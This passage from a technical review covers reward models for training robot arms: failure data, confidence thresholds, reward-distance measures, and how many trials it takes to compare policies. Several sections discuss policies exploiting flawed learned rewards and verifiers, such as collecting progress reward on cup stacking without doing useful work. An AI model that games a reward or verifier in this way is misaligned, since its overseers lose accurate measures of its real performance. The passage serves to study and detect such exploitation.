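Because GVL works by prompting, a designer can show it failures without retraining. Tian and colleagues tried three kinds of example. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and placing, where the mistakes were easy to see. Adding a score for every moment of the failed attempt improved accuracy by about 10%, even on pouring and tool use.

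RoboArena has no moment-by-moment scores, so the researchers had GVL produce ten sets of scores for a pair of rollouts. They kept a set that ranked the pair as the human evaluator had, and used its scores for the worse rollout as the example. This requires only one human judgement per pair, but a model that ranked pairs at random would get the order right at least once in ten tries 99.9% of the time. Matching the human ranking therefore does little to ensure that the score drops when the robot makes its mistake.

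The examples also came from the same tasks as the test rollouts, so the results suggest that failures at a task help a model judge that task, but not that they help it judge a new one. Tian and colleagues did not train a robot on the improved scores.

### Four ways to record a failure

In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam and colleagues compared four sources of failures on five tasks with a Franka arm: putting a spoon on a plate, putting tape in a box, taking the lid off a pot, pouring from a cup and stacking cups. The table lists the sources from most to least expensive per recording.

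| Source | Work for each recording | Who or what labels it | Recordings per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided motion | Move the arm through a failure by hand, put the objects back, replay the motion on camera | Person | 5 |
| Policy rollouts | Run an existing policy on the arm | Person | About 20 |
| Human video | Act out the failure by hand, without the robot | Person | 20 |
| Simulation of the real scene | None after building the scene | Program | 30 |

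Each label gives partial credit from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Each set except the policy rollouts included one success per task. The simulated failures came from replaying a successful demonstration and changing one stage, for example by leaving the gripper open or releasing the object too early.

A policy rollout took roughly half as much work to collect as a guided motion, and a human video took far less. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues rank the data sources by effort but don't give times in minutes, and simulation's place in the ranking depends on how many recordings are made in each scene. If a scene took three hours to build, the building time would come to six minutes per recording for 30 recordings, but 18 minutes for ten. With only ten, human video might take less time than simulation. Policy rollouts may also take less extra work than the ranking suggests, because a laboratory that is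 about to train on the robot will record some anyway and only has to label them.

The sources also differ in which failures they contain. Policy rollouts contain mistakes the robot actually makes, but can miss the less common ones. In Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment, the initial policy pulled the wrong drawer in 14.1% of rollouts. At that rate, a set of ten rollouts would contain no example of this mistake about 22% of the time, and a set of five about 47% of the time. A person filming failures can record this one on the first attempt, but only if they think of it. None of the seven edits that produced the simulated failures makes the arm choose the wrong object.

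### Training on the repaired rewards

Thiruvenkadam and colleagues adapted a separate copy of Robometer to each source by training a small set of added weights and the model's output layers. All the copies learned from the same successful robot demonstrations, so they differed mainly in the failures they learned from. The researchers then used each copy to train the arm to remove the lid, to pour and to stack the cups.

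The training method, DSRL, leaves a pretrained policy unchanged and trains a small network to choose the random noise from which that policy generates its actions. The reward combined Robometer's progress score with a penalty of 1 for every step until success. A person judged success, so the failure data had to improve only the progress score. After a warm-up phase that was the same for every reward, online training took 10,000 steps per task, or about 11 minutes of motion at 15 steps a second.

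Policies trained with the unadapted Robometer succeeded in an average of 40% of trials. Those trained with the adapted versions averaged between 60% and 73.3%, with guided motion highest. Each average covers 60 trials, 20 per task. The trials were run in random order, and the evaluator did not know which reward each policy had trained on.

The best source led to 44 successes and the worst to 36, a difference that could easily be chance. The improvement over the unadapted reward, which led to 24, is more convincing even for the worst source. But the settings list only one random seed for the robot training, so these counts don't show how much the results would vary if the researchers trained the policies again.

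Much of the improvement came from cup stacking, where training on the unadapted reward had cut the pretrained policy's success rate from 45% to 5%. Some cups were already stacked at the start, and Robometer estimated about 50% progress before the arm had moved any of them, so the arm could collect much of the progress reward without doing anything useful. If the laboratory had noticed the drop and kept the original policy for this task, the average success rate over the three tasks would have been 53% instead of 40%.

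Results on the other tasks were more mixed. On pouring, success rose from 35% with the unadapted reward to 60% with the one adapted to simulated failures. In one failed attempt that people gave a credit of 0.4, the unadapted model's estimate rose to 0.77 just because the cup moved. On the lid task, success was already 80% with the unadapted reward and ranged from 70% to 100% with the adapted ones. Taking the lid off changes the image abruptly, and every version of the model detected the removal. A laboratory with a task like this may have little reason to collect failures.

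### When more recordings made the reward worse

To compare many more versions of the reward, Thiruvenkadam and colleagues collected 250 rollouts from two other policies and had people label them. With five recordings per task, every data source improved Robometer's ranking of these rollouts. Guided motion helped most, and human video helped more than policy rollouts even though it showed hands instead of a gripper.

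Adding data soon stopped helping. Human video gave similar results with 5, 10 or 20 recordings per task. Adding simulated failures helped up to 10, but with 25 to 30 the reward was worse than without adaptation. Ten policy rollouts per task worked as well as five guided motions, but 20 rollouts were worse than no adaptation.

The extra data may not have caused the decline. Training ran for three steps per recording, so doubling the data also doubled the length of training. The longer training may have moved Robometer too far from what it had learned on a million earlier rollouts, and the same might have happened with the smaller set if training had lasted as long. Training on 20 recordings for the number of steps used with 10, and on 10 for the number used with 20, would separate the two explanations. Until then, a laboratory with 20 labelled rollouts should try stopping the training earlier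 rather than discard half of them.

Visual realism also mattered only with more data. With five recordings per task, untextured simulated images were as useful as realistic ones. With ten, the realistic images improved the reward further, while the untextured ones made it worse than the unadapted version. The two sets came from different simulators, so appearance may not explain the whole difference.

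To find the best amount of data, the researchers used the 250 labelled rollouts to choose which version of each reward to try on the robot. That is five times the 50 recordings in the largest set they chose, and the cost ranking doesn't include these rollouts. A laboratory that can collect only ten failures per task can't repeat this selection, so it may not do as well with the same data.

### Adapting a model or prompting it

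Thiruvenkadam and colleagues also put five labelled example recordings per task in GVL's prompt. GVL's accuracy barely changed, whichever source the recordings came from. Tian and colleagues had found clear gains with the same method, but they used GPT-5 instead of GPT-4o. Their largest gains on difficult tasks also came from moment-by-moment scores, while Thiruvenkadam and colleagues gave only one score for each whole recording. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

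It is reasonable to try prompting first because it takes less work. If prompting doesn't lower the scores of a few known failures, the same recordings can be used to adapt a trainable model. Robometer is a favourable case for adaptation because it already had extensive training on robot failures. The study did not test whether ten recordings would help as much with a model that lacked such training.

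### Better scores, but not always better robots

The labelled rollouts were also used to check whether a more accurate reward trains a better policy. Across the 15 combinations of reward and task on the real arm, success after training had a correlation of 0.40 with the reward's ranking accuracy and 0.24 with its accuracy at detecting successes. Neither correlation was statistically significant. The clearest warning was for the unadapted reward on the cups, which scored poorly on both measures before training with it ruined the policy.

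In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between reward accuracy and success after training. They compared versions of one model from different stages of its training, starting with the original model, so some of the rewards were probably much worse than others. Most of the rewards on the real arm had already been repaired to some extent, and a relationship is harder to detect among rewards of similar quality. The 15 combinations also mix easy and hard tasks, and almost any reward works on an easy task.

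### Making failures out of successes

Designers can make failure examples from successful videos instead of recording real failures, as ReWiND and RoboReward do. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes what these examples leave out. Reversed videos show a robot losing progress by moving backward, but not failures such as a cup slipping from the gripper. Pairing videos with the wrong instructions teaches a model to tell tasks apart, but doesn't show it near misses, such as a robot putting the right object in the wrong place.

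None of the 27 systems tested on 1,117 real robot videos reliably detected lost progress. When a robot lost progress between two moments, Robometer's score fell in 26% of cases. The smaller RoboReward model's score fell in only 4%, partly because its five grades are too coarse to register most changes.

Simulators can produce the missing failures. The method in *DenseReward* does this by turning off collision avoidance, shifting the point where the gripper closes, or twisting the arm until the object falls. Removing all failures from the training data raised the reward model's average error in estimating progress from 0.081 to 0.131. On a real arm, adding the model's scores to the reward raised success from 60% to 80% at stacking cups and from 40% to 70% at putting a ball in a basket. Each result comes from ten trials, so the gains are only two and three successes. These tests compared training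 with and without the model, so they don't show how much the failures contributed. The dataset was also large, with about 27,000 episodes.

Another approach generates new failure clips from a few real ones. In *FailureGen*, Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala (2026) started with 80 recordings of a two-armed robot moving reels of electronic parts. Failures occurred in 35 of the recordings. They applied the motion from a failed attempt to the scene from a successful one and used a video-generating model to predict what would happen, which produced 75 usable clips. In a separate session, a failure detector trained on the real and generated clips found 33 of 36 failures and raised no false alarms in 41 clean episodes. The best detector trained on real clips alone found 28 failures and raised five false alarms. These results are promising for such a small dataset, but nobody has yet used the clips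 to train a reward or a policy.

Much larger collections can support more detailed rewards. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFailAtlas*, collected 124,354 simulated rollouts, about 70% of them failures, and labelled part of the collection with what went wrong and when. Policies trained on a reward that penalised predicted failures succeeded in 50.6% of simulated tests, compared with 40.0% for those trained on a reward that predicted only progress and success.

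In one of their comparisons, which fixed the total at 4,739 rollouts, spreading the rollouts over 50 tasks instead of 10 raised the error on the original ten tasks from 0.120 to 0.139 but lowered the average error over all 50. A laboratory that has a small budget and needs a robot to do only a few tasks should therefore probably record failures at those tasks only.

Zhao and colleagues also had an operator take over on two real tasks after the policy had failed, such as by missing a grasp, and complete the task. Training the policy to imitate these corrections gave a success rate 7 percentage points higher than training on the same amount of ordinary demonstrations, with 50 trials per policy and task. This method needs no reward, so a laboratory with an operator available has reason to compare it with labelling failures for a reward model.

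### Withholding reward when the model is unsure

A reward model could also refuse to reward anything it doesn't recognise, which would require no failures. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RARM*, built such a model from ordinary videos and one successful demonstration per task. It compares the robot's last five frames with every short clip in the demonstration, and takes the position of the best match as an estimate of progress, p. The estimate changes only if the match is good enough and further along than any before it:

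new p = position of the best match, if the match score reaches the threshold and the position is ahead of the old p

new p = old p, otherwise

The robot earns 1 whenever p rises and 0 at every other step. It can't collect more reward by rocking back and forth, because it must get further than before. But the reward doesn't depend on the size of the rise, so a robot that passes through 20 clips one at a time earns 20, while a faster one that skips every second clip earns 10. A robot that drops the object also keeps the reward it has already earned.

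Yang and colleagues tested RARM on a two-armed robot with four tasks: opening a drawer, taking an eraser out of a box, passing an object between arms and folding clothes. They trained with DSRL, as Thiruvenkadam and colleagues did. Each figure in the table is the average success rate over the four tasks, from 120 test trials. Before training, the average was 16%.

| Training rollouts per task | Reward for success only | Unadapted Robometer | RARM |
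|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 27% | 31% | 45% |
| 60 | 41% | 40% | 65% |
| 90 | 53% | 45% | 85% |

RARM with 60 rollouts did better than the success reward with 90, so one demonstration reduced the practice the robot needed by at least a third on average. The savings varied by task. When folding clothes, the robot succeeded in only 4 of 30 trials after 30 training rollouts with RARM, but in 25 after 90. The unadapted Robometer again hurt performance on one task, passing an object between the robot's arms. After 90 rollouts, the robot succeeded in 5 of 30 trials, compared with 14 when it learned from the success reward alone.

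There is less evidence for the confidence threshold itself. In an ablation on two simulated tasks, removing it made training less successful. The researchers also compared one successful and one failed attempt at folding clothes. The failed attempt earned half as much reward as the successful one with the threshold, but almost twice as much without it.

Such a threshold checks how closely an attempt resembles the demonstration, so it should work best on failures that look unfamiliar. An arm opening the upper drawer may look enough like one opening the middle drawer to pass. A robot that does the task in a different but valid way may earn no reward. Tian and colleagues make a related objection to relying on a model's own uncertainty. Without examples of failures, a designer will find it very hard to measure how often the model rewards them.

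Nobody has compared RARM with a version of Robometer adapted to failures. The two studies used different robots and tasks, and each compared its method with the unadapted Robometer. The two methods' data requirements are compatible, so a laboratory could begin training with one demonstration and a confidence threshold, then label the failures from its first 30 rollouts and use them to find which mistakes the threshold lets through.

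## How can a revised reward be checked before robot trials are spent on it?

A team can find many faults in a revised reward without moving the robot. It can compare it with another reward on recorded data, rank stored rollouts, retrain a policy in simulation, and score the result with other reward models. These checks catch only faults that appear in the recordings or the simulator, so the team still needs robot trials. The usual 20 to 40 trials can confirm only large improvements.

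### Measuring the distance between two rewards

The cheapest check compares two reward functions directly, without training a policy. Simply subtracting one from the other would be misleading, because two rewards can have very different values and still rank all policies in the same order, as a sparse reward and its potential-based version do. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, developed a distance called *EPIC* (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores such differences. It first converts each reward R into a standard form:

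C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

S and S′ are random states, A is a random action, and E is the average over these draws. Suppose a designer adds the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R, and let Φ̄ be the average potential. The four terms of the formula then change by

- γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)
- γ²Φ̄ − γΦ(s′)
- Φ(s) − γΦ̄
- γΦ̄ − γ²Φ̄

These changes add up to zero, so the standard form is the same with or without shaping. The second step takes many transitions (single steps from one state to the next) and calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms:

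EPIC distance = √[(1 − ρ)/2]

The distance is 0 if the two rewards differ only by shaping and scale, about 0.71 if they are unrelated, and 1 if they are opposites.

EPIC can reveal differences between rewards that don't show up in the trained policies. Gleave and colleagues describe two rewards for a small grid with a cliff. When every move goes as planned, both lead to the same best route, but if the agent sometimes slips, one makes a detour away from the edge worthwhile. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27. A robotics team that trained on both rewards in a simulator without slipping could wrongly conclude that the two were equivalent.

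### When the data miss the difference

The distance depends on which transitions the team includes. Suppose the true reward is 1 when the middle drawer opens, and the proxy is 1 when any drawer opens. If only the middle drawer opens in the data, the rewards match everywhere and the distance is 0. If the data contain 1,000 transitions, of which 100 open the middle drawer and 100 the upper one, the correlation is 0.67 and the distance is 0.41. (This leaves out the first step for simplicity.)

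Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to show that a measured distance between rewards can miss a harmful error, depending on which rollouts are used. A simulated point had to move around a wall to a goal, and Mirage matched the true reward except near one distant spot, where it was higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on an expert's rollouts and 0.017 on random ones, but 0.397 on a mixture of the two. Policies trained on Mirage had an average true return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward.

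A theorem limits the regret of the policy that is optimal under the proxy:

regret ≤ 16K‖R‖₂ × EPIC distance/(1 − γ)

‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. K must be large enough that no transition is more than K times as frequent under either reward's optimal policy as it is in the data. With K = 1, ‖R‖₂ = 1 and γ = 0.99, a distance of 0.01 limits regret to 16. If a transition is ten times as frequent under one of the optimal policies as in the data, K must be at least 10 and the limit rises to 160, which is more than the maximum return of 100 for rewards between 0 and 1. If the data omit that transition, no value of K is large enough and the distance places no limit on regret.

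*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's first step evaluates learned rewards on transitions unlike their training data, where their values are inaccurate. For example, a randomly drawn pair of states might have the gripper jump across the cabinet in a single step. In *STARC* (2023), Skalse, Motwani and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with regret, while an alternative that also accounts for how the environment responds to actions reached 0.856.

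A team rarely has the true reward to compare with, but it can measure the distance between the old and revised rewards and watch the recordings on which they differ most. A person can then see what the revision changed and judge whether it was an improvement. Even when a reference reward is known, closeness to it may not show that a revision is better, since rewards closer to the benchmark's did not reliably train better policies in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. That study measured EPIC distances on transitions from competent policies, so it would have missed differences between rewards on behaviour that such policies avoid.

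### Ranking rollouts the team already has

If a team has stored rollouts and knows which ones succeeded, it can check whether a new reward scores the successes above the failures. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes CARD, which uses this check to decide whether to train on a reward written by its language model. CARD trains on its first reward without a check, because it has no rollouts yet. It then scores the stored rollouts under each revised reward and trains on that reward only if the ranking is at least about 80% accurate. Otherwise, it shows the language model the accuracy and two example rollouts, and asks for another revision.

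Policies trained on CARD's rewards did about as well as or better than those trained on expert-designed rewards on 10 of 12 simulated manipulation tasks. CARD used an average of 14,182 language-model input and output tokens, compared with 662,883 for Eureka, mainly because CARD writes one reward at a time while Eureka writes 16. Performance fell on all three tasks where Sun and colleagues removed the feedback from the ranking check. On one of these, unlocking a door, the feedback had led the model to add a large reward for finishing, after which success rose significantly.

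The check compares average reward per step, since failed rollouts often last longer and can accumulate more total reward. But training maximises the total. Suppose an arm gets 0.6 per step when it opens the drawer in 100 steps, and 0.5 per step when it hovers beside it for 300. Opening the drawer has the higher average, so the reward passes the check. However, hovering has the higher total, 150 compared with 60, and its return is still higher after discounting at γ = 0.99. A team should therefore compare total returns as well.

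A reward can also pass an 80% threshold while consistently misranking one kind of failure. In Luo and colleagues' test of Robometer, 72 of 424 failures involved the wrong drawer. A reward that ranked all 72 above every success, but ranked everything else correctly, would get 83% of the success–failure pairs right and pass. Calculating accuracy separately for each kind of failure would expose the fault, if the stored rollouts include that kind. Even high offline accuracy is only a rough guide, since it correlated only weakly with success after training in Thiruvenkadam and colleagues' robot tests.

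### Training a second policy

A learned reward can work for the policy trained alongside it but fail to train a new one. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) call this a *relearning failure* in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They learned each reward from simulated comparisons while a policy trained on it, then froze the reward and used it to train new policies from random starting parameters.

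In one experiment, a simulated two-legged robot had to run forward. Each reward was learned from 2,000 comparisons, while the first policy's total training varied from 1 million to 8 million steps. Training the first policy for longer improved it but made the fresh policies worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a well-trained policy supplies mostly good rollouts for comparison, so the reward is learned from few examples of clumsy behaviour and gives poor guidance to a fresh policy, which starts out clumsy. They did not find the same trend in a small grid world.

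In another grid world with two rooms, the agent was supposed to stay in the inner room. The first policies rarely visited the outer room, so the learned reward there was largely arbitrary and sometimes very high. Some fresh policies went there and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five reward networks eliminated these failures, because when one network gave an accidental high score, the others usually did not. Averaging barely changed the first policies' performance, so testing only those policies would not have revealed the problem.

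Gleave and colleagues had found a clearer example in their maze. With two versions of a method that learns rewards from demonstrations, the policies trained alongside the reward had returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but new policies trained on the finished rewards averaged −27.3 and −30.7. Both rewards were also far from the true one by EPIC distance, so the check that takes less compute would have given a warning here.

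Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on their repaired rewards for traffic, insulin and epidemic control, and all three rewards still produced near-optimal behaviour. But performance on the insulin task got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair, so they recommend retraining for the same number of steps.

All of these experiments were simulated. On a real arm, the equivalent test would restart training from the original pretrained policy instead of random parameters. The test matters if an operator corrected the robot while the team was revising the reward, since the first policy may have succeeded because of those corrections. A team can skip the test if it wants only the finished policy, but if it plans to reuse the reward for another robot or a longer training run, it needs to know whether the reward works without the first policy's training history.

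### Scores from reward models the policy never trained on

Once a policy has trained in simulation, the team can check whether its gains appear under other judges. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, surveyed roughly 150 *verifiers*, their term for anything that scores robot behaviour, including people, written rules and reward models. They propose scoring the first and last versions of a policy both with the verifier it trained on and with a panel of verifiers it never trained on:

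share of the gain that transfers = gain on the panel/gain on the training verifier

If the training score rises by 0.30 and the panel's by 0.27, 90% of the gain transfers. If the panel's score rises by only 0.03, the policy has probably learned to exploit its training reward. The ratio of the two gains becomes unstable when the training verifier's gain is small, so Wan and colleagues recommend reporting both gains. They also suggest giving the panel the rollouts that the training verifier accepted and reporting how many the panel rejects.

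A panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, training on either Robometer or RoboReward increased wrong-drawer failures, so each would be a poor check on the other for this error. A rule that measures how far the middle drawer has moved would be a better panel member, even though it doesn't apply to other tasks, and taking this measurement in simulation requires no extra effort.

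In their survey, Wan and colleagues found that this kind of testing is largely undeveloped in robotics. Researchers usually measure how often a verifier agrees with people on a fixed set of rollouts, but training pushes the policy toward rollouts that the verifier scores too highly. Wan and colleagues found no shared benchmark for how easily a policy can exploit a verifier, and no controlled robotics study measuring the gap between a verifier's agreement with people and the benefit of training on it. Studies of language models had already measured both. Researchers also rarely report how often the human labels are wrong.

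The survey's literature search ended in early July 2026. Luo and colleagues' October study has since filled part of the gap, but it covers only a few tasks and mainly one kind of failure. There is still no general measure of which reward models withstand training best.

### What 30 successes in 30 trials establish

Trials on hardware are the most expensive check, but they include whatever the simulator and the recordings leave out. If a policy has a true success rate of p, the probability that it succeeds in all of 30 independent trials is p³⁰. This probability is 5% at p = 0.905, so 30 successes in 30 trials give a one-sided 95% lower bound of about 90% on the success rate. Twenty successes in 20 trials give a lower bound of 86%, or 83.2% with the more cautious two-sided interval in *Physical AI* (2026).

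Comparing two policies takes many more trials. The table assumes a 5% significance level and independent trials. *Power* is the chance that the test detects the difference. The 356 comes from *Physical AI*, and the other figures follow from the same standard approximation.

| True success rates | Trials per policy for 80% power | Power with 20 trials each | Power with 40 trials each |
|---|---|---|---|
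| 60% and 90% | 32 | 60% | 89% |
| 60% and 80% | About 80 | 28% | 50% |
| 60% and 70% | 356 | 10% | 15% |

Robot studies typically use 10 to 60 trials per policy, and many of those described so far used 20 to 40. With 20 trials per policy, a team would miss an improvement in success rate from 60% to 80% almost three times out of four. The measured success rate of a single policy is also imprecise. According to *RoboLab* (2026), the margin of error around a 50% success rate is about 30 percentage points with 10 trials and 10 points with 100.

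These calculations also assume that one trial does not affect the next. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) warns that this assumption fails when a robot works without resets, because each job starts in the state the previous one left. Thirty attempts in one continuous session may therefore provide much less evidence than 30 separate ones.

If a team trains one policy on each of two rewards and tests each one 80 times, it may learn which policy is better but not which reward is better, because the difference could come from chance in training. Comparing the rewards requires several training runs on each, which is usually practical only in simulation.

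### Getting more from each trial

A team can run fewer trials by starting both policies from the same set of scenes. An awkwardly placed object then affects both policies, and the test depends on how often one succeeds where the other fails. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that 57 matched pairs, or 114 trials, can detect a 20-point difference that would otherwise take about 160 trials.

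Stopping early can save more trials, but it requires a test that allows repeated checks. If a team runs an ordinary test after 20 trials, finds no clear result and adds another 20, its chance of a false positive rises above 5%. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that allows the team to check the results after every trial. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier tests of this kind.

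A later method, from Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, also accepts partial credit. It starts with an evidence score of 1 and updates it after each pair of trials:

new evidence = old evidence × [1 + ξ(new policy's score − old policy's score)]

Scores lie between 0 and 1, and ξ sets how strongly each pair counts. If the new policy is no better, the evidence has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the team can stop and declare an improvement if it reaches that value. With ξ fixed at 0.5, this would take eight pairs in which only the new policy succeeded, provided the old policy never succeeded alone. The actual method adjusts ξ as results arrive. It reduced the number of trials by up to 70% compared with fixed-size tests. Partial credit often separated policies faster than success alone, but it can be misspecified like any other reward. If opening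 the upper drawer earns half a point, the test may favour a policy that opens the wrong drawer more often.

Simulation can also make real trials more informative. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real trials with many simulated ones. If a policy succeeds in 80% of 2,000 simulated trials, but its success rate in 40 scenes tested both in simulation and on the robot is 10 points lower on the robot, the corrected estimate is 70%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that pairing real and simulated trials in this way can reduce the number of hardware trials by up to a quarter if their results are closely correlated, but not at all if the correlation is near zero.

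### An illustration with 100 robot trials

The following plan is an untested illustration. A team has revised the reward for opening the middle drawer and has 100 robot trials left. Its pretrained policy succeeds about half the time and opens the wrong drawer about 10% of the time.

| Step | Robot trials | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Compares the old and revised rewards on stored recordings |
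| 2 | 20 | Runs the current policy and labels each outcome |
| 3 | 10 | Guides the arm through failures it wants the reward to penalise |
| 4 | 0 | Trains a fresh policy in simulation and scores it with other judges |
| 5 | 30 | Trains on the arm, with a pause after 15 rollouts |
| 6 | 40 | Tests the final policy in scenes chosen beforehand |

Step 2 has a 12% chance of producing no wrong-drawer failures, so the team stages some in step 3. It might record five openings of the upper drawer and five attempts that drag the whole cabinet. The team then checks the ranking for each kind of failure, and whether wrong-drawer rollouts score above the rollouts they could replace. If the reward fails, the team can revise it and rescore the same 30 recordings without using another trial. After several revisions, though, the reward may fit those recordings so closely that passing is only weak evidence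 that it will rank new rollouts correctly.

At 40 seconds per rollout, step 5 takes 20 minutes, about as long as Dong and colleagues' system needed on average. A person labels the first 15 rollouts during the pause. If five or more open the wrong drawer, training has probably made the failure more common, because the original rate would produce that many only about 1% of the time. Stopping there leaves 55 trials for another attempt.

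In step 6, a person judges success without looking at the reward. If the policy succeeds in 36 of 40 trials, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its success rate is 79%, well above the starting rate. If it never opens the wrong drawer in those 40 trials, that failure could still occur up to 7% of the time. Lowering this limit to 3% would take about 100 trials without a wrong drawer, the team's entire budget.
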